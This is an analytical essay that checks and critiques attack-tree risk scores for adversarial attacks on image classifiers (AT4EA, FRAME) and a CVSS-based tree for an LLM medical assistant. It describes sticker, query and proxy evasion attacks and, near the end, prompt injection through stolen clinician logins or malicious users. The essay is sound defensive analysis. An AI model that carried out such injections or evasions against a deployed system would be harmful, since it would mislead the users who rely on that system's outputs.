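An attribute node or the goal, with children that score $S_i$ and have weights $w_i$, then scores $\sum_i w_i S_i$.

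Yamaguchi and Aoki call the ease-of-use value a "frequency" because they reason that attackers use an algorithm more often if it is easy to run. They assign 0.9 to any algorithm in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, and 0.7 to the rest. The library's documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, includes the adversarial patch, so that algorithm gets 0.9. RP2 was available only as experimental code, so it gets 0.7. Adding RP2 to the library would raise its value by 29% without any change to the algorithm or the car.

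This multiplication also affects which algorithm ranks as best. Yamaguchi and Aoki assume that attackers choose the most successful method, but the formula takes the maximum after multiplying by ease. If RP2 had an error rate of 0.6 and the patch 0.5, the patch would score higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. An attacker who already had both programs running would still use RP2 because of its higher error rate.

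The weights on the upper branches also represent frequency, but of whole classes of attack. For road signs, Yamaguchi and Aoki expect physical attacks to be more common than digital ones, because a digital attacker has to generate images in real time and get them into the car. In the bottom attribute layer, they use weights of 0.1 for white-box, 0.3 for proxy and 0.6 for query attacks. When there is no query branch, the weights are 0.1 for white-box and 0.9 for proxy attacks.

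These weights are judgements. In conventional security, an analyst can sometimes calculate similar numbers from records. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *How hard can it be?*, using MITRE's catalogue of attack campaigns. For each intermediate goal, such as stealing a password, they calculated each technique's share of all the recorded uses of techniques for that goal. These frequencies cover only attacks that became public, and the catalogue doesn't record how often a technique succeeds.

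### The sticker attack with numbers

Suppose an analyst scores two versions of the sticker attack. In the white-box version, the attacker obtains the car's model and runs RP2 on it. In the proxy version, the attacker shows 200 test signs to a car of the same type to learn which signs it can recognise, then trains a substitute model on public photographs of road signs.

Published tests give rough error rates for RP2. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and fooled a classifier in 80% of stationary test conditions. They had trained it on GTSRB, the road-sign photographs that Yamaguchi and Aoki also used. For the proxy version, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used two substitute models to make RP2 stickers and tried to hide a stop sign from two commercial car models. One of the four combinations worked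 in all three runs, and the others never worked. These results give an error rate of 0.80 for RP2 and 0.25 for its proxy version. A real analysis would measure both on the same classifier and for the same kind of mistake, since hiding a sign is different from making the car misread it. The ease-of-use values follow Yamaguchi and Aoki's rule, and all the other leaf values are invented for illustration.

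| | White-box stickers | Proxy stickers |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 |
| Best algorithm | 0.56 | 0.175 |
| Get the model's details | 0.02 | – |
| Show test signs to a car | – | 0.04 |
| Collect public photographs | – | 0.1 |
| Put the stickers on the sign | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All conventional steps | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
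| Scenario | 0.00112 | 0.00007 |
| Minimum queries | – | 200 |

With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the "iterative" node above the two scenarios scores

$$0.1 \times 0.00112 + 0.9 \times 0.00007 = 0.000175.$$

Three more weights lie between this node and the goal. If the analyst expects 80% of all attacks to be physical, 70% of those to be individual and 90% of those to be iterative, the branch contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.000175, or about 0.000088, to the goal. The other branches add their contributions to this.

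The query calculation is shorter. The algorithms need no queries because the attacker runs them on the substitute. The test signs are the only conventional step that requires queries, so the scenario needs 0 + 200 = 200. The calculation leaves out the white-box scenario because an attacker with the model can run the algorithm without querying the car. Every node from the scenario up to the goal has the value 200, unless another black-box branch needs fewer queries.

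These scores are low mostly because of the conventional steps. In their experiments, Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each one a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, so every additional step divides a scenario's score by at least ten. If the analyst followed the ATLAS entries and split "put the stickers on the sign" into making the stickers and reaching the sign, with 0.1 for each, both scenarios would score ten times lower, though the attack would be no harder. The score can therefore depend more on how finely the analyst describes a plan than on the measured error rate.

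### The paper's own example

Yamaguchi and Aoki illustrate both calculations with a simpler tree, which has a single attribute layer and these values:

| Branch | Best algorithm | Conventional steps | Scenario score | Weight | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | not given | not given | 0.0072 | 0.1 | – |
| Proxy | 0.54 | 0.0004 | 0.000216 | 0.3 | 500 |
| Query | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.6 | 700 |

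The proxy attacker has the better algorithm, but the query scenario scores about a hundred times higher. The query attacker needs only one conventional step, gaining access to the model, while the proxy attacker needs three. One of those is collecting a public dataset, which has a probability of at most 0.1. That seems low for something anyone can download, and raising it to 1 would make the proxy scenario at least ten times more likely.

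The weighted sum of the three scenario scores is 0.0143, but the diagram shows 0.00109 at the root. Rearranging the weights can't explain the difference, because the query branch alone would contribute at least 0.1 × 0.0225 = 0.00225. The root value is probably a mistake in the illustration, and it doesn't show that the scores for real systems are wrong.

The two numbers at the root describe different attackers. The minimum of 500 queries comes from the proxy attack, while most of the attack score comes from the query attack, which needs at least 700. Yamaguchi and Aoki intend the minimum to help a defender set a query limit. In this example, a limit of 500 would stop both query algorithms, which need 700 and 1,300 queries, but would not affect the proxy attack.

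Each algorithm also has only one error rate and one number of queries. In practice, a query attack that stops early still sometimes fools the classifier, so a limit slightly below 700 wouldn't reduce the attacker's chances to zero. An analyst could represent this by entering the same algorithm several times, with a different number of queries and measured error rate each time.

### A choosy attacker and a population with fixed habits

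The attack score models attackers in two ways. The maximum within a scenario represents an attacker who compares the available algorithms and uses the best. The weighted sum above the scenarios represents a population in which fixed shares of attackers use each class of attack, regardless of how well it works.

Older attack-tree methods tend to assume one kind of attacker. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, reports that in 2005 Yager described the two kinds of attacker behind the usual OR rules for probabilities, and thought that one of them, the attacker who tries everything, was unrealistic in most situations. The survey also covers a series of models in which attackers choose the most profitable attack and don't attack if the costs exceed the gains. None of these attackers would keep using a poor method out of habit.

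The mixture has some merit, because an attacker who plans to put stickers on a sign can easily run two algorithms and keep the better result, whereas switching to the car's camera feed would take different skills and different access. The weighted sum also avoids counting a shared step twice, an error that affects many trees. A step such as "put the stickers on the sign" can appear in several scenarios, but each attacker in the population follows only one of them.

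However, the mixture makes the score depend on where an algorithm happens to sit in the tree. Suppose the stop-sign tree has no one-step branch yet, so its "individual" node scores 0.000175, the same as the "iterative" node below it. Researchers then publish a one-step algorithm, and the analyst adds a branch for it that scores 0.00005. If the new branch gets a weight of 0.2 and the old one keeps 0.8, the node's score falls to

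$$0.8 \times 0.000175 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 = 0.00015.$$

Adding an algorithm to the attackers' options makes the car look 14% safer. If the new algorithm had been iterative and had joined the list in an existing scenario, the score could only have stayed the same or risen.

As in the earlier example with three routes, fixed weights also favour defences that close a whole branch. If a query limit stopped every query attack in the paper's own tree, the weighted score would fall by 95%, from 0.0143 to 0.0008. Taking the maximum at the root as well would give a reduction of only 68%, from 0.0225 to 0.0072. Fixed weights don't favour a defence that weakens one algorithm in a list, because the attacker there can already switch to the next best. The 95% figure is a fair estimate for the weeks after the shop or carmaker introduces the limit, if attackers are slow to change their methods, but 68%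 is safer for planning a defence that has to last for years.

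## What the tree calculated for four defences of an image classifier

Yamaguchi and Aoki tried AT4EA on three image classifiers they had trained. Two are the road-sign classifier and the shop's clothing classifier from the earlier examples. The third diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the attacker wants to discredit its supplier by causing wrong diagnoses.

The error rates came from running 13 attack algorithms on a test set of 50 images, with every alteration kept below a fixed size. Most of the other numbers in the trees were judgements, including the probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 for the conventional steps and the route weights described earlier.

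| | Road signs | Pneumonia | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes in the tree | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| Algorithm leaves | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Conventional steps | 23 | 28 | 18 |
| Attack score | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Minimum queries | 215 | 10 | 50 |

The clothing score is about 20 times the road-sign score and 120 times the pneumonia score. These scores don't confirm that uploading a picture to a shop is easier than tampering with a hospital's X-rays, though it seems to be, because the analysts built that intuition into the trees as guessed probabilities. The scores also have no unit, such as per attempt or per year.

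The minimum numbers of queries probably come from a rule of thumb rather than from measurements. The road-sign dataset has 43 categories, the clothing dataset has 10 and the X-ray dataset has 2, and each minimum is exactly five times the number of categories. The black-box route that needs the fewest queries is a proxy attack, in which the attacker first queries the real model to learn its categories, so Yamaguchi and Aoki seem to have allowed five queries per category. For the clothing classifier this gives 50, which they used as the query limit.

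### Scores with each defence

They tested defences on the clothing classifier only:

- **Adversarial training.** They retrained the classifier and measured all the error rates again.
- **Harder proxy training.** They trained the attacker's substitute model on half as much data and measured the proxy attacks again.
- **Harder query access.** They halved the probability of the conventional step "Query Model Access".
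- **Query limit.** The shop blocks any account that sends more than 50 queries. In the tree, every algorithm that needs more than 50 gets a score of zero.

Harder query access and the query limit involved no new experiment. Their scores show what follows if the defence works exactly as described.

| Defence | Attack score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | – |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | +50% |
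| Harder proxy training | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | −1% |
| Harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | −49% |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | −97% |
| Adversarial training + harder proxy training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | +50% |
| Adversarial training + harder query access | 7.95 × 10⁻⁴ | −24% |
| Adversarial training + query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | −99% |
| Harder proxy training + harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | −49% |
| Harder proxy training + query limit | 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ | −97% |
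| Harder query access + query limit | 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ | −97% |

The query limit cuts the score to about 1/37 of its original value, and adding adversarial training cuts it to about 1/80.

### What each route contributes

The paper doesn't break these scores down by route, but subtraction does most of the work. The score at the goal is a weighted sum, and the query limit removes the query attacks and nothing else. Whatever remains must come from the white-box and proxy routes. In units of 10⁻⁵:

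| | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Query route | 102.2 | 156.7 |
| White-box and proxy routes | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 105 | 158 |

The query route accounts for 102.2, or 97%, of the undefended score. Making query access harder halves that part, which roughly halves the total. Half of 102.2 plus the remaining 2.8 is 53.9, and the published figure is 53.8.

Adversarial training lowered the combined white-box and proxy contribution by 53% and raised the query contribution by 53%. The total rose because the query contribution was much larger to begin with. If a query limit has already removed the query route, adversarial training cuts the remaining contribution by about half. Yamaguchi and Aoki write that it "prevented white-box attacks" and reduced the error rates of most proxy attacks to zero. But the two routes together kept 47% of their contribution, so either some white-box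 attacks still worked or a few proxy attacks still worked well.

Most of the 1% fall in the table for harder proxy training is due to rounding. With the query limit in place, harder proxy training lowers the score by about 0.02 units, from 2.79 to 2.77. The limit doesn't affect proxy attacks, so the reduction should be about the same without it, or about 0.02% of the undefended score.

### Why did adversarial training make the query attack worse?

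The paper attributes the increase to a rise in one query algorithm's error rate, but doesn't name the algorithm or explain the rise. The algorithm may have been SimBA, which makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. SimBA scored 0.56 with 100 queries. Dividing that score by its ease-of-use value of 0.9 gives an error rate of about 0.62. If SimBA accounted for the whole query contribution, a 53% increase would bring its error rate to about 0.95.

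Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran SimBA on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack succeeded on 43% to 85% of images against five standard models and on 22% to 28% against two adversarially trained ones. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet and concluded that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most of them. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest proxy attacks, fell from 87% to 2%. Both studies used larger models and different images, so they don't show that the clothing result is wrong, but they make it a poor basis for a general rule that adversarial training helps query attackers.

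The kind of adversarial training may have played a part. Yamaguchi and Aoki's source for the technique is work on *ensemble* adversarial training, in which the training examples come from other models. This resembles a proxy attack, so it would make sense for the defence to work best against one. A loss of clean accuracy is a less likely explanation. If the retrained classifier had made more mistakes on ordinary images, those mistakes should also have shown up in the proxy results, most of which were zero.

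### A limit that never leaks

The score for the query limit leaves out attacks that succeed early. Tariolle and Yger found that, for most images, the attack on an adversarially trained model either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed to succeed before its budget ran out. If SimBA fools the clothing classifier on 10% of images within 50 queries, the query route contributes 102.2 × 0.10 / 0.62 = 16.5 units, the total is 19.3, and the limit reduces the score about 5-fold instead of 37-fold.

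The attacker could also use two accounts and send 50 queries from each. In the paper's worked example, the attacker has a 0.05 probability of gaining access to the model. If getting a second account is just as hard and independent of getting the first, the query contribution falls to 5.1 units and the total to 7.9, a 13-fold reduction. If anyone with one account can easily open another, the limit achieves nothing. Experiments on real limits are needed to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

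The score also depends on the choice of five queries per category. With ten per category, the proxy attack with the fewest queries would need 100, and the limit would be 100. Only attacks that need more queries than the limit are excluded, so SimBA, which needs 100, would remain and the score would barely change.

Whether adversarial training is worth adding also depends on how much the query limit leaks. Adversarial training lowers the white-box and proxy contribution by 1.48 units but raises the contribution of an unrestricted query route by 54.5. If the limit lets through more than 2.7% (1.48 / 54.5) of the query route's unrestricted contribution, the best-scoring pair of defences is worse than the limit alone.

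### Where the blocked attackers go

The query limit doesn't block the proxy attack, which uses exactly the 50 queries allowed. Those queries also belong to a conventional step, and the rule checks only the algorithms. The calculation doesn't move the blocked query attackers to the proxy attack, because its weights stay fixed, so it in effect leaves them out.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to fixing attackers' choices in this way. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker is sure to choose B, the defender should defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only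 against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. A query attacker gets this kind of information with very little effort, by seeing whether the shop blocks the account.

Yamaguchi and Aoki don't recalculate their score for attackers who move, but their published numbers are enough to do it. If the blocked attackers spread over the other two routes in the existing proportions, the white-box and proxy weights both grow by the same factor:

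$$\frac{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6}{0.1 + 0.3} = 2.5, \qquad 2.5 \times 2.79 \times 10^{-5} \approx 7.0 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This is the most the score can be under that assumption. In parts of the tree without a query route, the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 already add up to one and don't change. The reduction is therefore at least

$$\frac{1.05 \times 10^{-3}}{7.0 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 15,$$

compared with 37 if the attackers disappear.

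They might not spread out so evenly. If they all moved to the white-box route, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.7, and the score could reach 7 × 2.79 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The limit would then have reduced the risk only about 5-fold.

A seller whose account gets blocked seems more likely to try a proxy attack but, oddly, this barely changes the tree's score. With the limit in place, halving the probability of query access lowers the score from 2.79 to 2.77 units, so all the surviving scenarios that need access contribute only about 0.04 units in total. In the paper's worked example, the proxy attack is one of these scenarios. If that holds throughout the clothing tree, tripling the weight of the proxy route adds less than 0.1 units, and the reduction is still about 37-fold.

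That reassuring result depends on the low probabilities assigned to the proxy attacker's conventional steps, including the doubtful figure of at most 0.1 for collecting a public dataset.

### Error rates from 50 images

An error rate of 0.62 on 50 images means that the attack worked on 31 of them. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.62 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50}} = 0.62 \pm 0.13,$$

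or roughly 0.49 to 0.75. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals from this formula tend to be too narrow on small test sets. In their simulations, supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays accurate on small samples, or a simple Bayesian one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise warns against another common choice, intervals made by repeatedly resampling the data, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Both papers are about language models, but the statistics of yes-or-no results are the same for images.

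Here the Wilson interval is 0.48 to 0.74, so the choice of formula hardly matters. The choice is much more important for the proxy attacks that had zero successes in 50 attempts after adversarial training. The usual formula gives them an interval of zero width, as if the attack could never work, while the Wilson interval is 0 to 0.07.

If SimBA supplies the whole query contribution, the undefended score ranges from about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.25 × 10⁻³ for error rates between 0.48 and 0.74. With attackers who disappear, the query limit then reduces the score between 29-fold and 45-fold. The random choice of images also can't easily explain the harm from adversarial training, because the interval for an error rate of 0.95 starts at about 0.84, well above 0.74. None of these intervals covers variation between training runs.

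The tree's own arithmetic introduces a smaller bias. It gives each list of algorithms the highest score measured for any of them, and that score tends to reflect chance as well as the algorithm's strength. If two algorithms each have a true error rate of 0.5 and the analyst tests them on separate sets of 50 images, the higher of the two results will average about 0.54.

*QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents software that propagates such uncertainty from the leaves of an attack-defence tree to its goal. Each leaf gets an estimate, a margin of error and a probability that the true value lies within that margin, which the software can derive from data. Someone would have to extend the method to AT4EA's weighted sums, and would also need intervals with higher confidence at the leaves. The clothing tree has 32 leaves, and if each had an independent 95% interval, the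 chance that every interval contained the true value would be only 19%.

More test images would make the error rates more precise but would not improve the values for the 18 conventional steps, which are guesses. The fuzzy numbers of Dang and colleagues suit these steps better because they can represent an expert's uncertainty without a sample.

### One guess changed tenfold

The probability of query access is a good estimate to vary because every query attack seems to depend on it. The published value is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. That might be right for a shop that vets its sellers, but if anyone can open an account, the probability is close to 1. The scores below, again in units of 10⁻⁵, can be calculated from the published ones because each route's contribution is proportional to the probability of its steps.

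| Defence | Published guess | Access 10 times less likely | Access 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 13 | 1,030 |
| Adversarial training | 158 | 17 | 1,570 |
| Harder query access | 54 | 7.9 | 510 |
| Query limit | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| **Reduction from the query limit** | **37-fold** | **4.7-fold** | **over 300-fold** |

The undefended score closely follows the guess, so its absolute value means very little. The size of the reduction is also unreliable. But the ranking is the same in all three columns, with the query limit first, then harder access, then no defence, and adversarial training last.

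Adversarial training alone would rank above having no defence only if query access were about 37 times less likely than the guess, or the white-box and proxy routes were 37 times more likely. The second case is plausible. If the shop uses a model that anyone can download, the probability of obtaining it is near 1, so a guess of 0.02 would have been about 50 times too low.

Two modest errors together would shrink the query limit's estimated benefit more than either alone. If query access is ten times less likely than guessed and the blocked attackers spread over the other routes in proportion, the limit could reduce the score by as little as 1.9-fold, from 13.0 to 6.9 units. It would then be hard to call the limit far better than harder access, which lowers the same starting score to 7.9.

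### A trade-off with one side missing

These scores measure only the defences' effect on attackers, although Yamaguchi and Aoki say that they show the trade-offs between defences. Yamaguchi and Aoki do not report the clothing classifier's clean accuracy before or after adversarial training, or estimate how many honest sellers would upload more than 50 photographs. In the tree, a limit of 99 photographs would stop a 100-query SimBA attack as completely as a limit of 50, and would let each seller list almost twice as many products.

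Leaving out harm to legitimate users matters most for the winning pair of defences. The query limit alone removes 97.3% of the original score, and adding adversarial training raises this to 98.8%. For that extra 1.4% or so, the shop has to retrain its classifier and may misclassify more of its honest sellers' sneakers. Adding a term for harm to legitimate users could easily reverse the choice.

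## Scores based on expert ratings and published results

Yamaguchi and Aoki filled in their clothing tree with numbers from experiments and guesses. Other methods score attacks without new experiments, using what a system's owners know about it, success rates in published papers, or the severity grades that security teams already give to software flaws.

### FRAME: a questionnaire and a score out of ten

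*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated method that doesn't use a tree. It scores each attack in a fixed list of attacks on machine-learning systems from 0 to 10. Five of these are evasion attacks: one white-box attack, two query attacks and two proxy attacks. One query attack uses the target model's output scores, while the other sees only the winning category. The proxy attacks train a substitute model, either on the target's own training data or on similar data.

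Someone who knows the system answers 33 questions with one particular attacker in mind, such as a seller at the shop. Eleven ask how severe various kinds of harm would be, 18 ask about conditions that help or hinder the attacker, and four ask what kind of model it is. The person answering needs no knowledge of adversarial examples, and a language model rewords the questions to suit the system. FRAME then calculates the score in four steps:

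1. It converts the relevant answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them to get the attack's feasibility, $F$. For a query attack that sees only the winning category, the answers include how easily the attacker can submit inputs, how much of the output they see, and how thoroughly the system checks inputs.
2. It takes the logarithm of $F$ and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the whole list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. This gives the normalised feasibility, $N$.
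3. It multiplies $N$ by a success rate, $R$, from published experiments. It does this separately for the digital and physical versions of the attack, then combines them with the "at least one" rule.
4. It multiplies the result by an impact rating, $I$, and by 10.

In symbols, with $d$ for digital and $p$ for physical,

$$S = \min\big(10 \times I \times [1 - (1 - N_d R_d)(1 - N_p R_p)],\; 10\big).$$

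Some answers override this calculation. For example, if the system shows only the winning category, every attack that reads the system's scores is rated zero. The shop could therefore use FRAME to examine the simple defence of no longer showing sellers the scores. The other query attack would stay on the list.

### Success rates from other people's experiments

FRAME takes its success rates from a database of attack records that ChatGPT-4o extracted from papers published since 2010. If the database contains experiments that match both the attack and the system, FRAME uses their success rates. Otherwise it loosens the criteria step by step and averages the success rates, giving closer matches more weight.

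Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. The same average could result if a fifth of the records were useless or if every record contained a small mistake. The kind of mistake also matters, since a wrong success rate does far more damage than a wrong conference name.

A record can mislead even when every field is filled in correctly. The fields that Shapira and colleagues describe include the attacked model, the dataset and the attacker's knowledge, but not the number of queries. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time after 10,000 queries would therefore look the same as one that needed only 100, although a query limit would stop the first and might not stop the second.

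### Why a query limit barely registers

The experts who reviewed FRAME asked for one more question in the questionnaire, about query volume. They pointed out that attacks with many queries are less feasible when somebody is monitoring the system. Without it, the shop's owner has nowhere to enter a limit of 50 uploads. The nearest existing question is about how easily the attacker can submit inputs. Answering "hard" instead of "easy" lowers $F$ by the same factor for query and proxy attacks, even though a proxy attacker may need to upload only one picture.

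The rescaling in step 2 then hides much of the effect. Suppose the query attack is the easiest on the list, with $F = 0.5$, and the proxy attack is second, with $F = 0.1$. Another attack is impossible, so its $F$ is zero. Zero has no logarithm, so FRAME adds a small constant to every $F$, say 0.001. The query attack then has $N = 1$ and the proxy attack $N = 0.74$. With digital success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, no physical version and an impact of 0.9, they score 7.2 and 3.3. If the shop makes it half as easy to submit pictures, both values of $F$ halve, but the query attack still scores 7.2 because it is still the easiest.

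Adding the missing question would help only a little. Suppose it let the shop record that a query limit makes the query attack ten times less feasible, with $F = 0.05$, and does not affect the proxy attack. The query attack's score would fall only from 7.2 to 6.1. The proxy attack's score would rise from 3.3 to 4.5, even though the attack is unchanged, because it would now be the easiest on the list. FRAME can therefore rank the attacks on a system at one moment, but the difference between its rankings before and after a defence is a poor measure of what the defence achieved.

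### A misprint in the impact formula

Each attack causes one or more kinds of harm, and the owner's answers give each kind a severity $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The paper's text explains that the impact rating increases with the number of harms and with their severity. The printed formula does the opposite:

$$I = \prod_i (1 - s_i).$$

A single harm with severity 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1, while one with severity 0.1 gets 0.9.

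The published scores can't have come from the printed formula. The query attack on one of the test systems, a malware filter for email, scored 7.48. Since the likelihood is at most 1, the impact must be at least 0.748. The formula would make the severity at most 0.252, near the bottom of the scale, yet the filter's owners singled out this attack as especially severe.

The obvious correction is $I = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$, which gives 0.9 instead of 0.1 for two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5. With this formula the score could never exceed 10, yet Shapira and colleagues cap it at 10 to avoid invalid values. They may have used $\prod_i (1 + s_i)$, which gives 2.7 for the same harms and does need a cap. But that product can never be zero, and they write that an impact of zero makes the whole score zero. Neither correction fits everything in the text, so it would help to ask for the code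 before trying to reproduce the scores.

### Six deployed systems and three experts

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems in use at various organisations. Three belong to e-commerce platforms and rank customer reviews, product pictures and search results. The other three are the email filter, a program that steers traffic in a mobile network, and a program that points a satellite's beams.

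The picture ranker is the case closest to the shop. Sellers upload photographs, and the platform picks the best one as the product's main picture. A seller can keep uploading altered versions until the platform picks one. In FRAME, this query attack scores 7.48 and the proxy attack scores 7.23, so even if a query limit removed the query attack completely, the highest evasion score would fall by only 3%.

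In Yamaguchi and Aoki's clothing tree, a query limit cut the score by 97%. The two systems differ, and FRAME's logarithm turns large differences in feasibility into small ones, while under Yamaguchi and Aoki's guesses the proxy attack was extremely unlikely. A shop that used both methods could get opposite advice about the same defence.

To check the rankings, Shapira and colleagues showed the questionnaire's respondents the five highest-scoring attacks for each system and asked whether these were the most serious risks. The respondents generally agreed. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then read a description of each system, discussed FRAME's output and filled in a joint assessment. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, with 8 for the picture ranker and 10 for both the traffic and satellite systems.

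This is weak evidence that the scores are right. The experts saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, and approving a plausible list is much easier than producing one. They also gave one group rating per system rather than three independent ones. They were not shown a rival ranking, such as one from another method or one with the attacks shuffled, so it is unknown whether they would have given that a 9 too. The owners' agreement is partly circular, because their severity ratings went into the scores. Owners who rate wrong outputs as the worst harm will get a ranking with evasion near the top and will tend to agree with it.

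The two perfect ratings also went to systems for which the database probably has few close matches. Computer vision makes up 56% of its publications and cybersecurity 21%, leaving 23% for all other fields, including networks. If the experts were judging the accuracy of the success rates, they should have found those two systems the hardest to approve.

In a stronger test, each expert would rank the attacks alone before seeing FRAME's list. Better still, researchers could carry out the attacks on a copy of the system and compare the results with the scores.

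### Adversarial training, with success counted twice

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a defence. They apply adversarial training to the review ranker and multiply each evasion attack's score by its success rate against models trained in this way:

$$S' = S \times R_{\text{new}}.$$

A new success rate of 0.3 lowers the score of the query attack on the review ranker from 5.984 to 1.795, and that of the proxy attack from 5.593 to 1.678.

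The original score already contains a success rate, from step 3, so the new score contains two. The correct update for a purely digital attack removes the old rate first:

$$S' = S \times \frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}}.$$

Shapira and colleagues don't give the old rate. If it was 0.8, the new score is 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.24, so adversarial training cuts the score by 63% instead of 70%. The ranking stays the same, because the three attacks unaffected by adversarial training have scores between 2.68 and 2.85. But if the old rate was 0.6, the new score is 2.99, and the query attack is still the greatest threat on the list.

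FRAME's printed rule makes every defence look useful. If adversarial training did nothing and the success rate stayed at 0.8, the score would still fall by 20%. It would fall even if the defence made the attack more successful. In the clothing tree, for example, adversarial training may have raised a query attack's success rate from 0.62 to 0.95. The correct update would raise the score by 53%, but the printed rule would lower it by 5%.

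### Standard vulnerability scores on an attack-defence tree

Security teams score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and public databases hold the scores of many thousands of flaws. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) attach these scores to attack-defence trees. Their example is a medical assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can read health records.

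For each step in the tree, they find a real flaw in some other product that resembles it and borrow the part of its CVSS grade that describes how easy it is to exploit. This exploitability is a product of four weights:

$$E = 8.22 \times \text{reach} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{privileges} \times \text{user interaction}.$$

An attack that works over the internet, has low complexity, and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value. High complexity lowers the second weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and the result to 2.22.

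An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children and an AND node the lowest. These rules reverse the ones for the skill an attack requires, because exploitability measures ease instead of difficulty. The severity of the harm is added only at the goal, and it is 3.6 points for each of the three goals in the example. The easiest attacks therefore score 3.89 + 3.6, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

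The main worked example is prompt injection, in which the attacker slips instructions into the text that the language model reads. It is the modelled attack closest to evasion, because the attacker changes an input to make a trained model give the wrong output. The attacker first needs access to the channel that carries the prompts. They can get it in five ways, including stealing a clinician's login, taking over a clinician's computer and being a malicious user. The attacker then has to write instructions that work.

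Each defence changes one or more weights. Stronger login checks, for example, raise the privileges that the attacker needs. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of defences, with costs on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high):

| Defences | Ease of access | Ease of injection | Whole path | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
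| Harden all five access routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the prompt text | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all access routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to approved devices makes it much harder to take over a clinician's computer, but an attack by a malicious user still has an exploitability of 2.84, which becomes the new maximum. Cleaning the prompt text lowers the score more and may cost less.

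In the same comparison for attacks on the orchestrator, the program that plans the assistant's tasks and calls its tools, checks on the running tasks alone lower the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Hardening access as well does not lower it further.

### Where the CVSS calculation goes wrong

Human approval of high-impact actions has the highest cost level but doesn't change the final score. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this as an advantage, since it helps the defender avoid paying twice for the same reduction. But the score stays the same because the method takes the lowest value at an AND node. If a clinician rejected nine out of ten harmful actions, the attacker's probability of success would fall by 90%, however hard it had been to get access. The rule is useful for judging how skilled an attacker must be, but it can't replace an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

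The cost levels have a different weakness. The second set of defences in the table contains the first set and several other controls, yet its cost level is 2–3, while the first set's is 3. This is because the range shows the costs of the cheapest and most expensive controls in the set rather than their total. Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted to find the greatest reduction per unit of cost, but these levels can't be used to find it. The levels do include inconvenience to users, from "invisible" at level 1 to a significant change in how people work at level 4.

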